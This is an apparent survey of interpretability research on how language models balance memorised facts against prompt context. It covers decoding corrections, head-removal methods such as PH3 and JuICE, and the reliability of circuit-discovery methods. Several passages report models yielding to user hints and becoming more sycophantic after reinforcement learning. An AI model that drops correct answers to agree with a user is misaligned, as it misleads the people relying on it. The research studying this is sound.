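Networks that grok usually see the same examples hundreds or thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their training text about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions. Performance on each group's questions improved only after the prediction error on its texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. Different groups improved at different times, so the model didn't generalise all at once.

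This is weaker evidence than the small-model experiments. Li and colleagues focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and grouped them by when that happened, so every group was guaranteed to show improvement. They also tracked which parts of the network processed each text, but did not isolate separate memorising and general circuits.

One result from the character-labelling task did hold in a larger, 12-layer model. When the example in the prompt was the same image as the character to be labelled, copying from the prompt persisted. But this model was also trained on artificial data. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic settings too, but they note that a language model has many circuits that each contribute to good predictions and don't divide cleanly into two groups.

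### Whether later training builds new pathways

After learning from general text, most models are fine-tuned, and many then go through reinforcement learning. Either stage could strengthen an existing pathway or build a new one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models keep track of entities in a text before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. Largely the same circuit tracked entities in both versions, and the fine-tuned version did better mainly because it handled information about position better.

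The result may depend on how well the model could already do the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which the models initially did badly. The circuit's components stayed similar, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components, which the paper describes as a new circuit forming. However, the method keeps only the most influential connections, so an existing connection that became stronger could appear new.

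The most direct evidence of reweighting comes from models that abandon a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and a false example. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they gave without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

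Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly, so they had few right answers to abandon. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. The behaviour is unlikely to have been learned from so few unrelated examples. Resetting eight attention heads identified in another version of Llama undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers, which suggests the tuning had activated an existing mechanism.

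Gupta and colleagues also compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The effect of the hints grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two of the models, they gave each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints that suggested an answer, this moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Some random sets of layers that included the layer with an important later head worked about as well in one model, but sets that avoided the circuit had much less effect. The circuit played only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple choice.

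Reinforcement learning may preserve existing mechanisms better than fine-tuning does. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit than fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can train a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies that were already in the pretraining data.

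Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how far each method moved the activation patterns associated with repetition and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. The average overlap with the original model was 0.745 after fine-tuning and 0.939 after preference optimisation, where 1 means no movement. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite these patterns, while preference optimisation mainly reweights them.

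But fine-tuning also changed the behaviour more than preference training did. On both measures of sycophancy, the versions fine-tuned to increase it and to decrease it scored more than 0.3 apart, while the corresponding versions trained on preferences scored less than 0.04 apart. Preference training may therefore have moved the patterns less simply because it changed the model less. Comparing the two methods at a point where they had changed the behaviour equally would show whether the method itself makes a difference.

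## Changing the balance while the model runs

Training sets how strongly each pathway acts, but researchers can change the balance between them while a model produces an answer, without altering its parameters. Some methods adjust only the final logits, while others weaken, strengthen or edit components inside the model. If such a change corrects an error without supplying the answer, the model must already have had a way to reach the correct answer.

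### Subtracting the answer from memory

LLaMA, a language model from Meta, read a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two". Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding* to correct such errors. The model processes the question twice, once with the document and once without it, and combines the two logits for every possible next token:

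adjusted logit = (1 + a) × (logit with the document) − a × (logit without the document).

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 changes nothing. Suppose a document says that Google developed the iPhone, the user wants an answer based on that document, and a is 0.5. The logits in this example are invented.

| Answer | With the document | Without it | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
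| "Google" | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × (−1.0) = 3.5 |
| "Apple" | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.75 |

"Apple" led by 0.5 before the adjustment, and "Google" leads by 1.75 after it. If d₁ is the logit difference with the document and d₀ the difference without it, the new difference is

d₁ + a(d₁ − d₀).

The method therefore extends whatever shift the document caused. Here the document moved the difference from −5.0 to −0.5, so any a above about 0.11 changes the answer. If the document had not moved the difference towards "Google", no positive a would have helped.

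A correction of this kind shows that the document supported the right answer relative to its rival, but not that a memory pathway outweighed the document in the same run, because memory may behave differently without a document. In the example, "Apple" scores 4.0 without the document but only 2.5 with it, so the run without the document doesn't measure what memory contributed to the run with it.

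The gains were large in early models. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, which uses the altered documents that Longpre and colleagues created, and from 23.8% to 34.0% with the original documents. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained less with the altered documents (73.0% to 77.1% in the 11-billion-parameter version) and lost accuracy with the original ones (85.5% to 82.5%). Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its earlier training on the questions.

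### False documents and documents that agree with memory

The formula does not account for whether the document is true. The document about the iPhone is false, and if the user had wanted to know the real maker, the same calculation would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In NQ-Swap, a model is rewarded for following false documents. One of them says that the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 10 episodes, when it had 23, and a model scores a point by answering 10.

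The method can also do harm when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose the document raises the probability of the right answer from 90% to 95%, and the probability of an irrelevant word it contains from 0.01% to 2%. With a = 1, each word's adjusted probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without it. That gives about 1.0 for the right answer and 4.0 for the irrelevant word, making the irrelevant word about four times as likely as the right answer.

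*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of this problem. Asked how many steps the CN Tower has, a model using context-aware decoding produced a sentence about a police officer who had climbed them quickly. The paper's own method, also called AdaCAD, sets a for each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. This divergence runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. In the iPhone example, if "Google" and "Apple" were the only possible words, a would be about 0.20 and "Google" would lead by 0.4.

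The researchers compared the methods on NQ-Swap and on 500 questions whose documents they had edited to match the model's own answers. COIECD, another of the methods, sorts cases into high and low conflict and treats the two groups differently. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 70B.

| Method | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
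| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the harm but loses more than half of the gain. It also doesn't detect which source is right. A false document that contradicts a well-known fact can produce a large divergence, and AdaCAD then pushes the model harder towards the falsehood. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) continues the work on side effects and aims to prevent what it calls "neutral regression".

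### Subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, also subtract one prediction from another, but both predictions come from the same run and no document is necessary. Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer and has a similar probability in all the layers they show, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones. DoLa scores each word by

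log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at an earlier layer).

If the probability of "Seattle" rises from 45% at the earlier layer to 50% at the final one, and "Olympia" rises from 5% to 30%, the ratios are 1.1 and 6, so DoLa chooses "Olympia". For each token, DoLa uses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability, because otherwise an absurd word whose probability rose from almost zero could have the highest ratio.

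DoLa relies on later layers adding knowledge. In the earlier example of a five-layer model, the right answer led by 2.1 after layer 3 and trailed by 0.9 at the end. If we ignore normalisation, subtracting layer 3's scores from the final scores would widen the deficit to 3.0. The same problem would arise with the wrongly labelled demonstrations that Halawi and colleagues studied, where late attention heads caused many of the errors.

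On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1% for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. But the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The share of questions the model declined also fell, from 38.1% to 8.2%, so much of the improvement came from answering more often. DoLa also made the models more likely to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition.

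### Removing heads that favour one source

Changing a model's internal components can give more direct evidence about the cause of an error. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked for the capital. They used only countries whose capitals the model could name from memory. Their method, PH3, uses path patching to measure how much each attention head affects the balance between the true and false capitals. The patching relies on a second prompt in which a placeholder replaces the false capital. PH3 then zeroes the outputs of the heads that most oppose the desired source, which can be either the model's memory or the prompt.

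The researchers call heads that favour the memorised capital *memory heads* and those that favour the prompt's capital *context heads*. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of capitals taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using capitals also worked on other subjects, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

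PH3 gives better evidence of competition than Yu and colleagues' reversal of a memory head, because it only removes what the heads contribute. The model must also name the right capital to be counted as correct, so damaging the rival answer would not be enough.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can give the answer it has memorized without recalling it. When the prompt stated both the true and the false capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but apparently by copying it from the prompt.

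### Heads that serve both sides

Dividing heads into memory heads and context heads works only if each head keeps its role. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether they do in Gemma 2B, using two kinds of false text. One was a single sentence, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of tennis", and the other was a persuasive paragraph that repeated the claim and praised his tennis career.

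The researchers used questions about capitals, each preceded by a single false sentence, to find the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. Under Jin and colleagues' definition these are memory heads, but the 2025 paper calls them context heads. The table shows the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points, when the researchers removed each head.

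| Head removed | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

The last two heads supported the memorised answer after a single sentence and the prompt's answer after a paragraph. Whole layers behaved similarly. Removing almost any attention or MLP layer made the memorised answer less likely when the prompt contained no false text, but more likely after a persuasive paragraph.

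The effects of removing individual heads also weren't additive. With a persuasive paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them alone had helped. Li and colleagues explain that removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. The self-repair described earlier could also contribute.

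They also show mathematically how one attention head can both recall facts about a subject and copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Their model has two layers with one head each. The first head marks each position with the previous word, as in an induction circuit. The second head uses those marks to find the word to copy, but it also attends to the subject and converts it into the stored fact.

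Let C₁ and C₂ be the second head's attention scores for the word to copy and for the subject, and let C₃ and C₄ be how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the fact. When a prompt contains both, the model gives the fact if

e^(C₁) × C₃ < e^(C₂) × C₄.

With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, so copying wins. Raising C₄ to 3 increases the right-hand side to 8.2, so the fact wins. The paper proves that ordinary training can produce such a head under simplifying assumptions, including a first layer that already works perfectly.

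In this model, removing only the first head stops the copying, and the second head then recalls the fact. But both heads support copying in the original run, so a method that removes every context head would also remove the second head, and the model would no longer recall the fact.

Competition is defined as requiring two pathways that researchers can weaken separately, but removing the second head weakens both. Researchers could still separate them by cutting the head's attention to either the copied word or the subject, which would preserve the other pathway because the head reads the two at different positions. Identifying a pathway may therefore require specifying where a head reads from and what it writes, as well as listing the heads involved.

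#### Running the model twice

The paper's method, JuICE, tries to work around heads whose roles change. It first scales each head up or down on four examples and keeps only those that have the desired effect in all three cases: with no false text, with one false sentence and with a false paragraph. It then runs the model on the prompt once without changing any heads and saves the outputs of the best ones. In a second run, it adds a multiple β of each saved output to the same head's new output. The correction therefore doesn't depend on how changes to earlier heads affect later ones.

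The table shows the average accuracy of recalled facts across six subjects. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals.

| Model and method | No false text | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| With PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| With JuICE's heads, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| With JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
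| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| With PH3 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| With JuICE's heads, one run | 80.2% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| With JuICE | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

The second run helps most in Gemma. Someone who knew that the whole text was false could delete it and get the unmodified model's accuracy, shown in the first column. JuICE would be more useful if only part of the text was wrong, but the experiments did not cover that case.

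JuICE can also make models rely more on the prompt. It raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over five datasets from 43.4% to 66.8%. The largest gain by far, from 24.5% to 75.4%, was on a dataset that involves completing proverbs with unusual endings, which Li and colleagues had used to choose the heads. On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding did better than JuICE in three of six models.

### Redirecting attention and editing features

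PASTA, the method in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), changes where heads attend instead of removing them. The user marks the part of the prompt that matters, such as the final instruction, and the method shifts attention towards it. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, reducing its attention to everything else has the same effect as increasing its attention to the marked text. If a head gives an instruction 10% of its attention, cutting the rest to a tenth and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 again raises the instruction's share to 53%.

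On four tasks that included long prompts and conflicting information, PASTA improved LLaMA 7B's accuracy by an average of 22% over prompting with examples. This gain shows that the model could use the marked words when they had more influence, but not that a rival pathway had been drawing attention away from them. The marking also adds information about which words matter, and would give away the answer if the user marked it.

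Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, edit features found with a sparse autoencoder. Their method, SpARE, compares activations from runs in which a model followed a document with runs in which it answered from memory. It keeps the features that best predict the choice and assigns each to the source for which it is more active on average. To favour memory, it removes the document features and raises the memory features to their usual level:

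h′ = h + α(memory features to add − document features to remove),

where h is the residual stream vector at the last token and α sets the strength. Only features that are already active can lose strength, and features already above their target level receive no addition.

On NQ-Swap, SpARE raised the share of memorised answers in Llama 3 8B from 26.6% to 47.5%. When used to favour the document instead, it raised the share of answers from the document from 42.7% to 77.7%. It beat context-aware decoding in both directions, which reached 33.7% and 65.7% respectively.

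When Zhao and colleagues removed the unwanted features without adding the others, the models gave neither the memorised answer nor the document's. If two complete answers had been competing and the edit had removed only one, the models should have given the other. The result fits better with a signal that selects which source the model uses, like the single direction that Minder and colleagues found, though the edit may also have damaged the models' ability to answer at all. Adding features without removing any worked worse than not editing the model.

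SpARE may also miss useful features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that choosing only the highest-ranked features is a poor strategy because it leaves out similar, lower-ranked ones, and reports better steering when these are included.

### Choosing a side and the cost to other abilities

None of these methods determines which source the model should follow. In context-aware decoding, the developer decides by setting a and choosing which text counts as the document. Li and colleagues leave the decision to the user and the application. Zhao and colleagues point out that the choice may not be binary, and suggest that another model could judge the sources. A system that retrieves both reliable and unreliable pages would need such a judgement for each claim, because a single setting for the whole prompt would strengthen the false claims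 along with the true ones.

Most of the tests also provide little evidence about unrelated abilities. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what else a model loses when they remove heads. One such loss appears in the table for Gemma, where PH3 lowered accuracy on prompts without false text by 17 percentage points. For book authors, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. JuICE largely avoided this loss, but it was tested only on factual recall and reliance on the prompt. In their work on bracket heads, Rai and colleagues also tested the models on general programming problems.

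The results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the benefit was smaller in some models trained to follow instructions. AdaCAD improved the average accuracy of four base models by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Among the instruction-tuned versions, it raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for Llama 2 13B and 1.0 for Llama 3 70B, made no difference for Llama 3 8B, and lowered Mistral 7B's by a point.

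More recent models may need the opposite correction, towards memory. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Jeripity Venkata tested already accepted almost every false sentence, so pushing them further towards the prompt would do little good. SpARE worked less well when steering towards memory. Developers who use a model through a company's interface often can't apply any of these methods, which require the model's full logits or access to its internal activations.

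### What a successful repair proves

The JuICE results for company founders suggest that it restored answers the model could already recall rather than supplying new ones. Without any false text, Gemma 2B named the right founder 47.0% of the time. This fell to 2.7% after one false sentence and to zero after a persuasive paragraph. JuICE raised accuracy to 39.5% and 43.2%, respectively, recovering most of the original accuracy without exceeding it. The results for book authors are less clear. JuICE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 55.6% to 86.5% even without false text, so it must have changed something besides the model's reliance on such text.

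A successful repair does not always show that the original error was a lost competition, because reversing a head can correct an error that removing it would not. Suppose the right answer trails by 0.6 and one head accounts for 0.3 of that. Removing the head leaves the right answer behind by 0.3, so this head alone did not decide the outcome. Multiplying its output by −2 changes its contribution from −0.3 to +0.6, and the right answer wins by 0.3. JuICE allowed values of β down to −3, which reverses a head in roughly this way, so its success is limited as evidence in the same way as Yu and colleagues' result from reversing a memory head.

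PH3 only removes heads, so its results on single false sentences are stronger evidence that the context heads had been outweighing the memorised answer. With those heads removed, Llama 3 8B gave the memorised answer about as often as it did without the false sentence. After a persuasive paragraph, PH3 restored accuracy only to 39.2%. JuICE reached 84.7% on the same prompts, so the model still had access to most of the facts, but the errors that remained under PH3 need not have come from a fixed set of heads opposing those facts.

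## Whether the comparison method creates the two pathways it finds

Most studies of competition start with two answers that the researchers have chosen, then ask which components favour each one. A sceptic could object that this procedure would find two opposing groups in almost any network:

1. The researchers pick the right answer and one rival before they look inside the model.
2. The logit difference then reduces each component to one number, positive if the component favours the right answer and negative if it favours the rival.
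3. Unless all the numbers have the same sign, they fall into two groups.
4. Finding two groups is therefore no evidence of two mechanisms.

### Two groups out of random numbers

If four components contribute +2, +1, −1.5 and −2.5 to the logit difference, the total is −1 and the wrong answer has the higher logit. Deleting the last component changes the total to +1.5, so the right answer now has the higher logit. This happens whatever the component does, whether it recalls a fact, favours common words or cancels something that an earlier layer wrote. If the contributions add up and at least one is positive, removing enough of the negative ones always "corrects" the error.

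Random numbers give the same result on a larger scale. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each head's contribution were drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the positive contributions would add up to about +5.7 and the negative ones to about −5.7, which would look like two strong competing mechanisms. On a prompt where the total was −1.2, removing the six most negative heads would typically make it positive, even though no head in this example has a function.

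The sceptic is right that the signs prove nothing. But on the next prompt, removing the same six random heads would be as likely to lower the right answer's score as to raise it. Halawi and colleagues chose five false-label heads on a toy dataset, and removing those heads also helped on other datasets, on average.

A consistent effect still doesn't establish a mechanism. A head that always makes famous cities more likely as answers would make the right answer less likely on every question about a little-known capital, even if it played no part in recalling capitals. Researchers also need evidence of what the head does before they can call it part of a memory pathway.

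Sorting components by sign can also hide a mechanism. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a small Pythia model that continues a numbered list with "4". Earlier work had traced this prediction to two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item in a sequence and one that copies from earlier lists. Both promote "4", so sorting by the sign of their effect on the logit difference would put them in the same group.

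### How results depend on the measurement

A component can appear to support the right answer or oppose it, depending on which wrong answer the researchers choose for comparison. If it adds 2 to the right answer's logit, 1 to one wrong answer's and 3 to another's, it contributes +1 in the first comparison and −1 in the second. Repeating the comparison with several wrong answers helps show what the component does. One that retrieves "Apple" should favour "Apple" over every alternative, while one that only suppresses "Google" should raise all other answers relative to "Google" by about the same amount.

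In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) still recommend the logit difference. They also consider it reasonable to use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole set of output probabilities has shifted.

They warn against measuring a patch's effect by the right answer's probability, because this can miss components that work against that answer. In one version of the task with Mary and John, the altered prompt gave the original right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. This measure detected only one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, while the logit difference detected both. With three unrelated names in the altered prompt, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the measure missed both heads. Ortu and colleagues attributed most of the "Redefine" errors to these heads,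 so a study based on probabilities could have missed the cause.

The results also depend on how researchers alter the prompt. They can swap a key word for a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum", or add random noise to its vector. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers at around layer 16, but swapping words did not. In the names task, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 58% of their attention. After noise was added, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible.

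Tests of a finished circuit are just as sensitive to how they are run. Wang, Variengien and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit for the names task with averages, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got some scores above 100% and some below 0%.

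A tiny transformer built from a known program shows one reason why replacing an activation and setting it to zero can give different results. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which don't vary between inputs. If researchers replace its activation with one from another input, the positions survive and the connection looks unnecessary. If they set it to zero, the positions disappear and the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, because replacement tests only what carries the differences between inputs, while zeroing also removes what the inputs share. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. A supposed rival pathway is more convincing if both methods find it.

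### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Copying only part of an activation can produce an effect that the model would not produce by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives.

| Hidden unit | Value for input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | x | 1 |

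Only C carries the input to the output, since A has no effect and B is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and copy in, from a run on 5, only the direction that combines A and B equally, A changes from 1 to 3 and B from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch appears to show where the network stores its input, but it changed the output through B, which the network never uses.

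Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model favour the wrong name, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer's activation increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

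Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that the same test would reject unit C, which really carries the input, because removing the part of C's direction that cannot affect the output leaves only a fifth of its effect. They also count the suspicious direction as a failure to find anything, since it changed GPT-2 small's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that three components with an effect of that size would together change the answer. But in a separate experiment on facts, Makelov's group trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work on any other pair.

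Comparing the effect of patching a trained direction with that of patching the whole activation is a useful check, but a larger effect from the direction doesn't prove that it is an artefact. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

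This objection applies most directly to trained directions, such as the one Minder and colleagues used to switch a model between memory and the prompt. Their direction was in the residual stream and worked across datasets, which makes an artefact less likely. Halawi and colleagues and Jin and colleagues removed whole heads, which doesn't recombine parts of an activation in this way, although zero may be an unusual value for a head's output.

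### Rivals that a single removal misses

The method can also miss a competing mechanism, which would make a failure caused by competition look like a missing capability. Mueller illustrates the problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one changes nothing, and a test that removes one cause at a time would miss both causes.

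Two early heads in a model might each fully activate a later component that adds 3 to the wrong answer's logit. If another pathway adds 2 to the right answer's logit, the logit difference (right minus wrong) is −1. It stays at −1 when researchers remove either head alone and rises to +2 only when they remove both.

Self-repair causes a related problem, because a backup component may become active only after researchers remove the main one. Mueller recommends removing components in groups and also switching on normally inactive components, but concedes that nobody had yet shown fully redundant causes operating together in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so removing one cause normally moves the logit difference even if the answer stays wrong. Researchers who record only whether the answer changed are therefore the most likely to miss a rival mechanism.

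### Several circuits for one behaviour

Another objection is that the pathways researchers find may be only one of many possible descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. As layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks, up to four, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, which learn many more.

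But the problem does exist in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind the names task in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and half of all pairs of those circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Mahale's program also described each circuit by its size and the layers that dominated it, and the descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs. Early layers dominated in the most common description, and late layers in the next most common.

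Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the descriptions differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The search therefore finds some real structure, but a single run is weak evidence that a particular layer contains a competing mechanism.

Two circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing only the connections might have led someone to conclude that common and rare tokens used separate mechanisms. Mahale's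 circuits, by contrast, were functionally almost unrelated, so it is unclear how often different circuits are interchangeable.

Models that behave identically can differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks with perfect accuracy on the same task. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19, and four units in 1.

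A claim of competition can hold without a unique list of components, as long as researchers can change the two influences separately. If changing any of several sets of heads would weaken the memory pathway without affecting the prompt pathway, any of those sets will do for the test. The claim that one particular head is the rival needs more support, such as the same result from repeated searches. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that resampling the data changes the circuit that a standard method finds, and offers a more stable method. Cases where the two pathways are closely matched may need particular care, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative groups of neurons were more common when the model's answer was less certain.

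### Where a fact is and where an edit works

To support a claim about where a model stores something, researchers often change that place and show that the output changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts in GPT-J. They located each fact by adding noise to its subject and finding the layers where restoring the original activations brought back the answer. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites part of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one.

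The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Location should have explained more if edits worked best in the layers where the fact seemed to be. ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, among other changes, and location never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

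The apparent location can also depend on wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, the same technique placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing. The mismatch between location and editing doesn't appear in every model, though. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, found that the two were strongly correlated across the layers of one model (0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33).

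Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model stores a fact and where the fact can be edited are different questions. A change in one layer can override information from others, so an edit may succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues add that an edit can work by activating an unused pathway.

Similarly, fixing an error by strengthening the heads that favour the right answer, as Rai and colleagues did with brackets, doesn't show where the error came from. Removing a suspected rival mechanism tests the cause more directly.

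### Choosing failures and components on the same data

Testing a repair only on failures makes it look better than it is. A change that randomly flips 10% of a model's answers to yes/no questions would correct 10% of a set of failures and spoil nothing, since every answer in the set was already wrong. On 100 ordinary questions of which the model gets 80 right, the same change would correct two answers and spoil eight.

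Choosing components by their effect adds a second bias. Chance tends to inflate the largest measured effects, so the chosen heads usually have smaller effects on new data. Testing on held-out inputs avoids this bias, and including questions that the model already answers correctly avoids the first one. Halawi and colleagues came close to doing both by testing the heads they found on other datasets and with correct labels.

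New inputs should differ in more than small details. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task worked on another. In seven of 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other.

### Which findings pass which checks

The table applies four checks to the better-supported cases. "Unclear" means that the published results don't settle the matter.

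| Case | Works on new kinds of input | Beats random components | Same role on other tasks | More than two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-label heads (Halawi and colleagues) | Yes: chosen on one dataset, effective on others | Yes | Partly: they copy labels in many classification tasks | In some datasets |
| Suppression heads (Ortu and colleagues) | Partly: the effect depends on subject and wording | Unclear | Yes: one of the two suppresses copied words in ordinary text | No: the replication's main rates leave out other answers |
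| Context heads (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, with smaller gains | Unclear | Doubtful: some heads change sides with the text | Yes: the model has to name the fact |
| Bracket heads (Rai and colleagues) | Weakly: test prompts change only an irrelevant number | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Hint-following heads (Gupta and colleagues) | Yes: heads from one version of Llama work in another | Yes | Partly: a modest role outside multiple choice | Yes |

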